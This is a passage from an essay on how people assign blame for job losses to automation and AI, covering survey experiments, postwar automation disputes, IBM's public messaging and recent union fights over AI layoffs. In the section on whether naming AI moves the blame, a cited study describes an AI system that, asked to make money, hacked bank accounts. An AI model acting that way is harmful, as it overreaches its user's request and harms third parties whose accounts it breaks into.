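| No closure (comparison group) | 9 | – |
| New technology | 14 | +5 |
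| Lower demand for the product | 15 | +6 |
| Bad management | 10 | +1 (not significant) |
| Production moved to France | 23 | +14 |
| Production moved to Cambodia | 29 | +20 |

The article about new technology raised support for tariffs by half, even though tariffs would not stop a machine from replacing a worker. Support for financial help for workers was already about 70 percent and rose significantly only when managers were at fault. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that readers then preferred to pay workers directly because tariffs would also have rewarded the bad managers.

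The experiment overstates misplaced blame in one respect, because participants could not choose to limit or tax the technology. Anyone who wanted the government to stop the closure rather than pay for its effects could choose only tariffs. Participants also said what the government should do, not who was at fault, and someone may favour tariffs as a practical way to save jobs without blaming foreigners.

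*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) dealt with the first of these problems by also asking about restrictions on technology. It gave some Americans direct cues about technology displacing workers. The cues made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs, but respondents remained reluctant to restrict technology itself. Nicole Wu argues that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it, so they look for other ways to protect workers and choose measures against groups they already consider unwelcome.

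The two studies differ on who turns to tariffs. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, the article about technology raised support for import restrictions by 8 points among Donald Trump's supporters but not at all among Hillary Clinton's firmest supporters. Republicans in Wu's study could choose immigration limits instead, which may account for some of the difference. Both studies suggest that people favor remedies their party already offers.

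Three experiments by Baobao Zhang, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, found that raising awareness of workplace automation did not reduce opposition to globalisation. If people opposed trade only because they misunderstood what was destroying jobs, the information should have reduced their opposition. It probably has other sources too, such as party loyalty or a dislike of foreign competition.

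Some people who lose work to machines may blame nobody. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared counties in federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Industrial robots and import competition reduced incomes by similar amounts, but voter turnout fell only in the counties more exposed to robots. Politicians in those years promised to help people who lost work to imports, but hardly any campaigned against robots. Turnout can fall for many reasons, so this is only indirect evidence about blame.

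### Whether naming AI moves the blame

People can blame both the employer and AI for layoffs, so an employer who names AI as the cause could turn people against the technology without escaping criticism. Evidence on AI layoffs suggests this happens, at least among staff. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues tracked comments about AI in employees' Glassdoor reviews. Ma (2026) reported in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that employees' sentiment towards AI fell sharply after companies announced layoffs due to AI.

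This is the most direct support for the view that talk of replacing workers harms AI's reputation, and it comes from real announcements rather than invented ones. But employees were reacting to the layoffs as well as to the explanation. Separating the two would require showing that layoffs for other reasons left opinions of AI unchanged. The employees may also have become angrier with their managers, since Ma's reviewers complained about both job security and poor leadership on AI.

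Resentment of AI may not extend to the companies that build it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* (2026) had 50 people judge a case in which a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. Earlier research cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that people who read about AI failures attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. These cases are poor models of a layoff, because the AI did something its user had not asked for, whereas an employer who buys software to need fewer clerks has made that decision itself.

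In a CBS News poll from May 2026, 78 percent of Americans suspected AI companies of wanting to replace people. The makers of AI have tried to shift some of the blame back to employers. Huang called it lazy to link AI to job losses, and *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway.

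Employers have some reason to expect less blame for layoffs if they attribute them to AI. In Ladreit's study, readers thought a food company's layoffs were more justified when machines were the cause. Blaming AI can also hide management's mistakes. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, bad management was the only cause of job losses that made people want to help the workers without also protecting the company. Whether investors respond well is less certain. Block's shares jumped, but Ma and colleagues found that the average share-price reaction to AI layoff announcements was close to zero.

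An employer might escape some blame by letting AI choose whom to dismiss. In six experiments with 2,794 participants, Choi and Chao (*For Me or Against Me?*, 2024) found that people considered an unfavourable decision fairer when AI made it than when a person did, because they thought of AI as unemotional. Reminding people that AI can be biased weakened this effect, so it would probably also be weaker among employees who have read about biased hiring software.

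AI works as an excuse for job cuts only if people believe it and think the employer had little choice. Headlines about Standard Chartered's cuts named AI, but critics still criticized Winters and the bank. Unite treated Barclays's use of AI as a pretext for cutting jobs. Both companies were profitable and were choosing to cut jobs, which makes replacing workers with AI look less like unstoppable progress and more like offshoring, a choice to put profit ahead of staff.

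Some laid-off workers suspect AI even when their employers don't mention it. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé software, surveyed 1,000 laid-off American workers in 2026. Employers had told 22 percent that automation replaced them, and another 31 percent suspected AI was involved, though no one had confirmed it. The 22 percent is far above the 1 percent who named AI in Gallup's survey, probably in part because Resume Genius asked about AI directly.

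In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios noted that research suggests the actual share of losses is smaller, but the two findings can be consistent because the poll also counted people the respondents knew. If each person knows the work history of 100 others, and three in every thousand people have lost a job to AI, about a quarter of the population will know of at least one case.

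Even so, some of those 27 percent will be wrong, and their mistake is the opposite of the one Wu described. Her respondents wanted to restrict foreigners after hearing that machines were taking jobs, whereas people who hear employers blame AI for cuts that were really about costs, over-hiring or offshoring may now want to restrict machines. Americans have also become much warier of AI since Wu's study, so they may be less reluctant to restrict it.

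## Earlier disputes over automation and what employers said in them

Few employers in earlier disputes over automation said that machines would replace their staff. Unions gave most of the warnings, while employers and machine makers promised that jobs were safe. These disputes are therefore better evidence about reassurance and bargaining than about talk of replacing workers. The fullest record is of American disputes over automation in factories, offices and ports between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s.

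### The Luddites and the terms of work

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, knitters had used stocking frames for two centuries. They mostly broke the frames of employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship or made shoddy stockings on wide frames, and often spared employers who paid the customary price. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, better fit the popular image of workers fighting their replacement, because the shearing frames they attacked could do their whole job. The government sided with the owners and sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

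Most later disputes were about the terms on which machines were introduced, and workers who object only to the terms may accept a machine in return for better ones. Employers often answered as if workers objected to the machine itself. FEE's *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), an essay from an American free-market foundation, said that mobs had attacked English mills because they feared for their jobs. It called this an understandable mistake and did not mention pay.

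### Automation reaches the car plants

RealClearBooks' *The Automation Myth* (2022) traces the modern use of the word "automation" to the Automation Department that Delmar Harder, Ford's vice president of manufacturing, set up in 1947. In the car plants the word had a narrow meaning, which a witness described to Congress in 1955 as moving parts automatically from one production process to the next. But people soon used it more broadly. The members of Congress who heard that witness applied it to every new automatic or electronic process, and to "improved know-how generally".

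The historian Jason Resnikoff thinks this vagueness suited managers. His *Labor's End* (2022) treats automation as an ideology, a belief that progress would inevitably abolish manual work. In the University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he said that the changes managers called automation often made people work harder without reducing the labour needed. Sometimes a few workers lost their jobs and the rest had to speed up, but often more people ended up doing the job than before. Jacobin's *The Weakness of Labor, Not Automation, Is the Greatest Challenge Facing Workers* (2023) makes the same case against talk of AI, which resembles the charge of AI washing.

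Amy Sue Bix (2000), in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, traces the American debate back to the Great Depression, when mass unemployment made people doubt that new technology would benefit them. Bix and Resnikoff disagree mainly about where the fear of machines replacing workers came from. In Bix's account, it grew out of hard times and was older than the word "automation". Resnikoff holds managers more responsible, because they popularised the idea that human labour was becoming obsolete. They can both be partly right, but managers' postwar vocabulary can't have created the fear if it already existed in the 1930s.

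Some of the job losses were real. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, told a congressional committee in 1955 that 41 workers on one engine-block line did what had once taken 117. According to Time's *AUTOMATION*, he warned that without planning the country would drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression". The car makers said more about their spending than about its effect on jobs. General Motors announced that it had spent $750 million on modernisation in one year, but a socialist newspaper complained, in an article preserved by the Marxists Internet Archive, that the company's figures did not show how many workers it would displace.

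Reuther did not try to stop automation but wanted workers to share in the gains. The union demanded a guaranteed wage, so that displaced workers would have an income while they retrained or moved. In 1955 it won a weaker version from Ford and then General Motors, in which the companies topped up state unemployment benefits for laid-off workers. Critics to Reuther's left thought it was utopian to expect employers and unions to solve the problem together. In 1963 James Boggs, a Chrysler worker in Detroit, predicted that automation would devastate the working class, and Black workers above all.

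Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, compared American unions between 1950 and 1975 and found that industrial unions, which represented many occupations, cautiously accepted automation, while craft unions, which represented only one, opposed it more militantly. This makes sense because when a machine abolishes one job in a car plant, the union still has members in the others, and some of them may gain. A typesetters' union has nobody left to represent once a machine can set type.

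### The promise of more and better jobs

Business leaders had begun to answer these fears before Congress took up the subject. In November 1954 the National Association of Manufacturers' pamphlet *Calling All Jobs* asked whether the new machines were the work of Frankenstein or of Eli Whitney, and promised Americans both better machines and more jobs. The day after Reuther's warning, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called such fears "just plain silly" in a speech and blamed them on "vicious propaganda". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950, despite the spread of dial phones, and that manufacturing employment had risen by 73 percent in fifteen years.

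These figures were less reassuring than they seemed. They compared employment with 1940, when about one American worker in seven was unemployed. A war had since filled the factories, so almost any industry would have looked healthy by comparison. Telephone operators also turned out to be a poor example, because automatic exchanges eliminated nearly all of their jobs over several decades.

A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report held Congress's first hearings devoted to automation from 10 to 28 October 1955. Ralph Cordiner, the president of General Electric, testified that automation was "not a menacing development" and that the company's improvements rarely put anyone out of work, because it let normal turnover absorb the change as people quit, retired or died. The company had hired about 40,000 people the previous year to replace those who left. General Electric (1955)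 printed a digest of the testimony in a magazine for its office staff, so that they could answer questions from friends and business contacts. General Electric wanted its employees to reassure the public, whereas Amazon's and Shopify's memos reached the public as instructions or warnings to employees.

Cordiner also made an economic argument that could be checked later. The company expected Americans to want 40 percent more goods and services by 1965, with only 14 percent more people in the labour force. Each worker would therefore have to produce about 23 percent more, and Cordiner argued that automation was the way to do it. The argument holds if people buy 40 percent more. If they bought only 20 percent more while output per worker still rose by 23 percent, employers would need slightly fewer workers than before, and there would be no jobs for the additional 14 percent.

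*Automation and Technological Change* (1955) is a subcommittee report of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report. The subcommittee's members were pleased that no witness, including the union leaders, had opposed automation. This agreement was partly due to who testified, namely company and union presidents, officials, engineers and professors. The members also deliberately passed over differences of emphasis to present as much agreement as they could. They acknowledged that some people would suffer, especially middle-aged workers whose skills a machine made obsolete, and found some promoters of labour-saving machinery "still apparently unaware" of its wider effects.

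The subcommittee called a prosperous economy by far its most important recommendation and saw no need for broad new economic legislation. It told employers to count retraining and displacement as costs against their savings from automation, but proposed nothing to make them do so.

Charles Yood, a historian who went through IBM's archives, said in Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* that office workers didn't believe managers who said nobody would be fired. Before buying a computer, companies sent efficiency experts to study each person's tasks, and having to explain their jobs to a stranger made clerks suspicious.

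The managers were mostly right about layoffs. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 20 companies where a new computer had affected 2,800 employees, and only nine of those employees had been laid off. But Yood thinks the number is misleading, because some firms moved people elsewhere and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed. Layoff statistics don't count jobs lost this way, which is also why AI's effect on hiring is hard to see in them today.

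### IBM and the "quick moron"

Historians of computing often repeat the story that around 1960 IBM played down machine intelligence, and even gave up research on it, because customers were afraid of being replaced. This is the nearest precedent for the case for restraint, though some parts of the story have much better support than others.

The fear of being replaced by computers appears in early press coverage. When the US Army unveiled the ENIAC computer in February 1946, newspapers called it an "electronic brain", a wizard and a robot. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) studied 43 of these articles and argued that their headlines shaped the public's idea of computers for decades. The British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times of London to object to the term "electronic brain", but the press kept using it. By the early 1950s, magazines were asking whether a mechanical brain could replace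 their readers.

IBM tried to calm people's fears about computers. Historians quoted in Mangrum's *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* say its president, Thomas Watson Sr., insisted on calling an early machine a "calculator" because "computer" had until then meant a person, and he thought the word would make people think of unemployment. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) describes a public relations effort that began in the early 1950s and included help with *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which a computer arrives in a broadcaster's reference library. IBM lent equipment and operators. In the film, the librarians expect to lose their jobs, but the machine proves simple-minded and harmless. Yood's archival research confirms that the business-machine industry ran a full campaign against the image of the computer as an electronic brain.

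The claim about AI research rests mainly on Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*. In a passage quoted in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a Taiwanese university, McCorduck wrote that programs that played games and proved theorems made IBM's sales executives nervous. They feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they began a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron". McCorduck wrote that IBM was also uncomfortable because shareholders had challenged its head, Thomas Watson Jr., about spending money on games.

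The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) confirms that IBM's interest in AI cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field. It doesn't connect this with customers' fears, but its chapter on AI drew little on company records. Work on chess and checkers continued at IBM.

Retellings have simplified the story beyond what the evidence supports. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and he published the prediction years after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. According to IT Jungle (2014), however, an IBM engineer brought the prediction back from the conference, and it frightened customers.

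IBM also talked publicly about machine intelligence. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, described how Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, had taught a computer to play checkers well enough to beat him consistently. Samuel expected businessmen to be discussing problems with computers within about twenty years, but insisted that people would "necessarily be on top". Burck added that many researchers disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people. So IBM clearly managed how it described its machines, probably with worried customers in mind. Their worry could plausibly have led IBM to end its AI research, but this is poorly documented, and the cost and the shareholders' complaints would explain the decision just as well.

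The campaign may have been meant to protect sales, and the number of computers in the United States did grow from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970. That growth doesn't show that reassurance worked, since the buyers were businesses, not the clerks who feared computers. Ensmenger found that most resistance came from managers, who saw computer specialists taking over some of their authority. Salesmen and consultants promised businesses great savings, but by 1968 only half of corporate users believed that the money had been well spent. Executives heard that the computer would transform their companies, while the public heard that it was a moron, and neither description was accurate.

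### The price of machines on the West Coast docks

Employers and dockworkers in the Pacific coast ports agreed on what workers would receive in return for accepting machines. The dockworkers belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges. Through years of bargaining and disruption, they had won rules on how many men must handle a load and how. These rules protected jobs but slowed down ships. By the late 1950s, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Bridges and other leaders had concluded that they could not hold out against new equipment indefinitely. The union was isolated from the rest of the labour movement, and the government ignored or harassed it. Its members also wanted pensions and health benefits.

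The union studied where shipping was heading and decided in 1957 to sell its work rules. After a small first payment in 1959, the ILWU and the Pacific Maritime Association signed their *Memorandum of Agreement* on 18 October 1960. It let shipowners bring in labour-saving devices and be "relieved of the use of unnecessary men", as quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. The phrase is about as blunt in ranking people as Bill Winters's "lower-value human capital". But the men it described had negotiated the agreement, which protected registered dockworkers from losing their jobs to the new methods and gave them a guaranteed level of earnings, higher wages and better pensions.

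FoundSF estimates that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. Employers paid about $29 million into the fund for the guarantees and early retirement, or about 15 cents for each dollar saved, in addition to raising wages. Bridges's critics had reason to think the union had settled for too little. The agreement also protected only men who were already registered, not those who might have become dockworkers later, and the port needed far fewer dockworkers once containers arrived in large numbers.

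The peace lasted about a decade. In 1971 the union struck for more than four months, partly over container work and the employers' right to choose their own steady crews. The dockworkers still gained more than employees who received only a promise, because shipowners needed the docks and lost money every day they were shut. They also don't fit neatly into Parker's division, since they were a fairly uniform trade that first resisted machines and then accepted them for payment.

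### Retraining, the 1966 commission and full employment

Congress acted only after the economy weakened. The table gives the average US unemployment rate in the years that matter.

| Year | Unemployment rate (%) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 4.4 | Congressional hearings on automation |
| 1958 | 6.8 | Recession |
| 1961 | 6.7 | Recession |
| 1962 | 5.5 | Federal retraining law |
| 1964 | 5.2 | Congress creates a commission on automation |
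| 1966 | 3.8 | The commission reports |

The recessions showed that demand might not keep up, which was the weak point in Cordiner's argument. In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for retraining people whose skills had become obsolete. As the economy recovered, skilled workers found jobs without retraining, and officials turned the programme towards young and poor people who had never had steady work. Alarm about automation continued, and in 1964 a group of academics and activists told President Lyndon Johnson that computers were breaking the link between work and income. Burck dismissed the group as "offbeat". That July senators held a hearing on creating a national commission to study automation, and Congress created the commission in August. The hearing is printed in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution*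 (1964).

The commission's members included Reuther, whose union had given the warnings, Watson Jr., whose company had given the reassurances, and the economist Robert Solow. They concluded in their February 1966 report that technology destroyed particular jobs but had not caused the high unemployment of the preceding years, which they blamed on demand growing too slowly. They still thought displaced workers needed much more help, and proposed public jobs for people who could not find other work, a minimum income for families and more free education. Congress did not adopt the minimum income.

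All of these measures were compensating policies. Nobody in government seriously proposed a restraining policy, and neither Reuther nor the dockworkers asked for one.

By the time the commission reported, unemployment was below 4 percent and the national argument was dying down. Most observers thought low unemployment had answered the fear of automation, and they were probably right in part. Employers' reassurances probably did little to calm the public, because they were loudest in 1955 and alarm was greater in 1962. A tax cut and the war in Vietnam did far more to fill jobs. Low unemployment also did not help everyone equally. The 1955 report had already named Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railways' switch to diesel engines had left lasting unemployment, and Black workers remained about twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed.

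Low unemployment also did little to improve the terms of work. In 1972 workers struck at General Motors' highly automated plant in Lordstown, Ohio, mainly because managers had cut crews and made the remaining workers do more. This fits Resnikoff's account better than the view that people simply feared for their jobs.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The earlier disputes count most against the case for restraint. Employers in the 1950s did what Jensen Huang now recommends, and workers distrusted them anyway. People might have been more frightened without the employers' campaign, but no pollster asked the same questions often enough for anyone to know. The case for candour has some support from the docks, where the union had three years to prepare. But the union learned what was coming from its own research and from watching the ports, not from an executive's warning. The view that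 conduct matters most has the most support, because the most durable peace came from a contract that shared the gains. That is only one contract, though, and many employers now face no union. About a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now.

Cordiner also told Congress that automation could not advance faster than people could adjust, because the machinery was hard to design, risky to finance and useless without a larger market. An insurer that wants its clerks to use a chatbot can buy a subscription and cancel it later, without building a plant. Large companies have still been slow to build AI into their operations, so the constraints Cordiner described may have weakened less than the ease of subscribing suggests.

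The most important difference is that workers displaced by earlier automation could move to other sectors. In their 1955 report, members of Congress expected automation to directly affect only a small part of the labour force. They listed trade, finance, entertainment and government among the fields that would largely escape, and they were right for a long time. Millions of people left factories, or never entered them, and took jobs in offices and services. AI is aimed at many of those jobs, and nobody has yet identified a sector of comparable size that could employ the displaced clerks.

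Low unemployment does not seem to be reassuring people this time. The US rate in October 2026 was lower than in 1955, the year of the hearings, yet the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs had been rising. Part of the reason may be that the job losses so far have fallen on people looking for a first job. Another may be that in 1966 nobody of Amodei's standing in the industry was telling the public to expect worse.

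## How workers and unions have responded

Workers who hear that AI will take their jobs can change how they behave at work, bargain over AI through a union, or campaign publicly against a particular announcement. Those provoked by an executive's words are likely to quote or answer them, while those provoked only by job cuts would probably have reacted the same way if their employer had said nothing about AI.

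### Inside the firm

Employees have become more concerned about job losses from AI, according to surveys by Mercer, a consultancy that advises employers on staffing and pay. Mercer's *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026), a press release on its yearly study, reported that 28 percent of employees had this concern in 2024 and 40 percent in 2026. It also reported that 62 percent of employees thought that leaders underestimated AI's emotional impact, and that only 19 percent of human resources leaders considered this impact when planning digital projects.

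Mercer collected the answers it labels "2026" in September and October 2025, before Block's layoffs and Bill Winters's remark, so they can't reflect either. Its nearly 12,000 respondents include executives, investors and human resources leaders as well as employees. Mercer also sells advice on the problem it describes. Gallup found American workers no more worried in August 2025 than in 2023. The 62 percent figure is Mercer's closest measure of confidence in leaders, but employees can think their boss misjudges their feelings and still trust what the boss tells them.

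Human Resources Director's *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on a Resume Genius survey in which 86 percent of laid-off Americans said the layoff had permanently changed their view of job security and employer loyalty. But all the respondents had lost their jobs, and the article doesn't compare those who blamed AI with those who didn't. The way companies dismissed people could explain much of the bitterness, since 42 percent learned of their layoff from a group webinar, an email, a chat message or a blocked account.

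Some employees hide their use of AI or resist it. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering 47 countries, 57 percent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide how quickly a chatbot does part of their work, but others may hide their use of AI because their employer forbids it or because they want the credit. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported in the same year that 31 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, which it defined to include refusing to use the tools. Neither survey measured whether executives' statements had prompted the behaviour.

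Few people seem to leave because of what executives say. According to Mercer's *Amid economic and AI anxieties, US employees are choosing to stay put* (2026), worry about job security has made many American employees more committed to their current employer. That is a sensible reaction to a weak job market, so executives can learn little from a low resignation rate about whether staff trust them. PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, linked bank staff's unease directly to chief executives' remarks. It cites an investment banker who joked about not being needed in five to ten years, but who had just used an AI tool to prepare for a client meeting. The tool may have alarmed the banker more than any chief executive's remarks did.

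### Limits on machines in union contracts

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, asked for limits on AI in early 2023, before any large studio had announced plans to replace writers with it. The studios rejected the proposal and offered yearly meetings about technology instead. The guild published that reply when the writers went on strike in May, and AI became one of the best-known issues in a dispute that was mainly about pay and staffing. The writers were reacting to the studios' refusal, since there had been no forecast or layoff.

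The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike lasted 148 days. Under the contract that ended it, studios can't count AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit. They can't require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The guild valued the whole package at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. Warner Bros. Discovery alone expected the writers' strike and an overlapping actors' strike to reduce its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. The AI clauses probably cost the studios little at the time, because they were hardly using AI to write scripts.

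In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, broke off contract talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was already letting lorries through an automatic gate without union labour. About 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days in October, and went back when employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years. The two sides settled the question of automation in January 2025 with a contract that bans equipment that runs without any human involvement and requires employers who bring in certain semi-automated cranes to add union jobs. The Pacific dockworkers had sold their work rules in 1960, but the eastern union kept most of its control and won the pay rise as well. It had more bargaining power than most office workers because closing those ports for three days threatened the whole country's trade.

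In January 2026 Hyundai showed its Atlas humanoid robot at a trade fair in Las Vegas and said it would deploy such robots from 2028. Its union in South Korea objected, although no Hyundai worker had lost a job to Atlas. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), the union predicted "employment shocks" and noted that the plan had sent Hyundai's shares to record highs. It also said that the aim of cutting labour costs had become visible, and warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement (The Korea Times, 2026).

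The robots then became part of the yearly pay talks. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, described the union in June as ready to strike for job protection. Partial strikes began in July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. The table compares the union's main demands with the agreement the two sides reached four days later.

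| The union's demand | The agreement |
|---|---|
| No robots without the union's consent | The company will share information on new technology and discuss employment when it starts new businesses |
| 149,600 won more base pay a month | 100,000 won (about $72), after a company offer of 80,000 |
| Bonuses worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit | Bonuses worth about 15 percent of operating profit |
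| A later retirement age | 65 instead of 60, if the law changes |
| Reinstatement of dismissed members | Refused, but the company will drop ten damages claims against the union |

Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers in 2027 and 2028. According to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026), 61.55 percent of voters accepted the deal. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) is hostile to the union's leaders, but it fairly compares the 500 new jobs with the nearly 10,000 that Hyundai had cut over the previous decade. The union gave up its veto over robots in exchange for a promise of talks, much like the yearly meetings that the Hollywood writers had refused.

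Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) overstates the role of the Atlas robot in the strike. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters story, listed higher bonuses and later retirement as demands alongside protection against AI. The union had also struck the year before. Record bonuses at the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had raised expectations across Korean industry, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026). The robot plan gave the union a new grievance, but a hard pay dispute would probably have happened without it.

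*Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (Yonhap, 2026) gave an industry estimate that the strikes stopped 55,200 vehicles from being built and lost Hyundai more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. Hyundai's own estimate, reported in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026), was over 1 trillion won. Lost sales are larger than lost profits, and the company hopes to make up some of the production later. Announcing the robots two years early pleased investors but also gave the union time to organise. That supports Dario Amodei's belief that early warning helps people prepare, though it also shows why employers may prefer not to give it.

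### Campaigns against particular announcements

The Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, withdrew job cuts it had attributed to AI after its staff disputed that reason. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that the bank told the Finance Sector Union in July 2025 that it would cut 90 roles. An AI "voice bot" that answers customers' calls would replace 45 of them. The bank said the bot was already reducing the number of calls staff had to take.

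Call centre staff could check this claim. According to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*, union members called it an "outright lie" and said that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had risen and that the 45 roles were not redundant. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reported that the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised and let the affected staff choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

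The workers got their jobs back after weeks of not knowing whether they could pay their bills. The bank lost the savings from 45 salaries, a trivial amount for a company of its size, and had to admit a mistake in public. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, said the bank had been "caught out trying to dress up job cuts as innovation". She was accusing the bank of AI washing, but the facts fit an honest misjudgement at least as well, because the bank had installed the bot and 45 jobs would hardly justify an elaborate pretext.

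The union was responding to the bank's factual claim about call volumes as well as to the job cuts. That claim was unlikely to offend anyone outside the call centre, but if the bank had said only that it was reorganising, the union would have had less to disprove. Employers who give AI as the reason for job cuts may please investors but also give a union its best argument, at least where staff can see the figures.

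Standard Chartered's case was nearly the reverse, because unions there objected to chief executive Bill Winters's phrase "lower-value human" and did not stop any cuts. Angelo Di Cristo, head of finance at UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, said Winters should remember that the bank was talking about "thousands of people and families, not human capital". Few union replies since 2023 have answered an executive's own wording so directly. Hoodline's *Standard Chartered CEO in Hot Water Over 'Lower-Value Human' Gaffe* (2026) added that the federation had promised to support local unions seeking a fair deal. Bloomberg's *Bill Winters ‘Lower-Value Human’ Apology Not Enough for Unions* (2026) reported the same rebuke after Winters had apologised.

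The union that represents the bank's staff in Singapore was much milder. Catherine Cho, executive secretary of the Banking and Financial Services Union, asked for early support and training, and for employers to consider retraining and redeployment first, according to Fintech News Singapore. The union also arranged career guidance and job fair visits for staff. It belongs to the National Trades Union Congress, which usually cooperates with employers and the government. Halimah Yacob, who had spent about thirty years in the same labour movement, spoke more harshly. Neither the federation nor the local union appears to have won more than the bank had already offered, apart from the apology.

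Unite criticised Barclays's plan to cut 5,000 jobs even though the bank had not used insulting language about workers. The union's general secretary, Sharon Graham, called AI an excuse for the cuts. DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026) noted that the bank had announced a 12 percent rise in quarterly profit and a £500 million share buyback on the same day as the cuts. Unite would almost certainly have objected to the job losses whatever the bank said about AI. It wanted retraining instead, and 财联社's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026) reported that the union was in urgent talks with the bank.

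Unite had some bargaining strength, having won an improved pay offer for Barclays staff in June (Unite, 2026). But it had little time, because the bank planned to finish the cuts within ten weeks. The bank also expected to spend about £600 million on restructuring in 2026, roughly twice its earlier estimate, so it was already heavily committed before the union could respond.

### Why many statements met no organised reply

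Some of the boldest statements led to no strike or contract dispute. Marc Benioff said Salesforce needed "less heads" in customer support, and Jack Dorsey attributed the loss of two-fifths of Block's staff to AI, but neither company had a union that could demand talks. Amazon's office staff had no union either. More than 1,000 of them signed an open letter in November 2025 criticising the company's rush into AI, but Amazon had no duty to negotiate with them.

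Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the share is even lower in software and finance, where executives have talked most about replacing people with AI. Workers laid off in these industries also tend to get more support. In the Resume Genius survey, about 15 percent of those laid off from technology or finance received no severance pay or other support, compared with 62 percent in retail and hospitality. American employers commonly require people to give up the right to sue in return for severance, so it can keep them quiet as well as help them financially.

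Unions are also divided. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, describes leaders who have embraced AI and members who resent it. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, argues that technology workers need ways of organising that go beyond labour law and workplace grievances. That is an activist's view, but unionised office staff have begun to bargain over AI. In May 2026, members of the New York Times Guild rallied for AI protections, better pay, health care and the right to work partly from home. As in Hollywood and at Hyundai, AI was one demand among several, so it is hard to say how many people would have taken part over AI alone.

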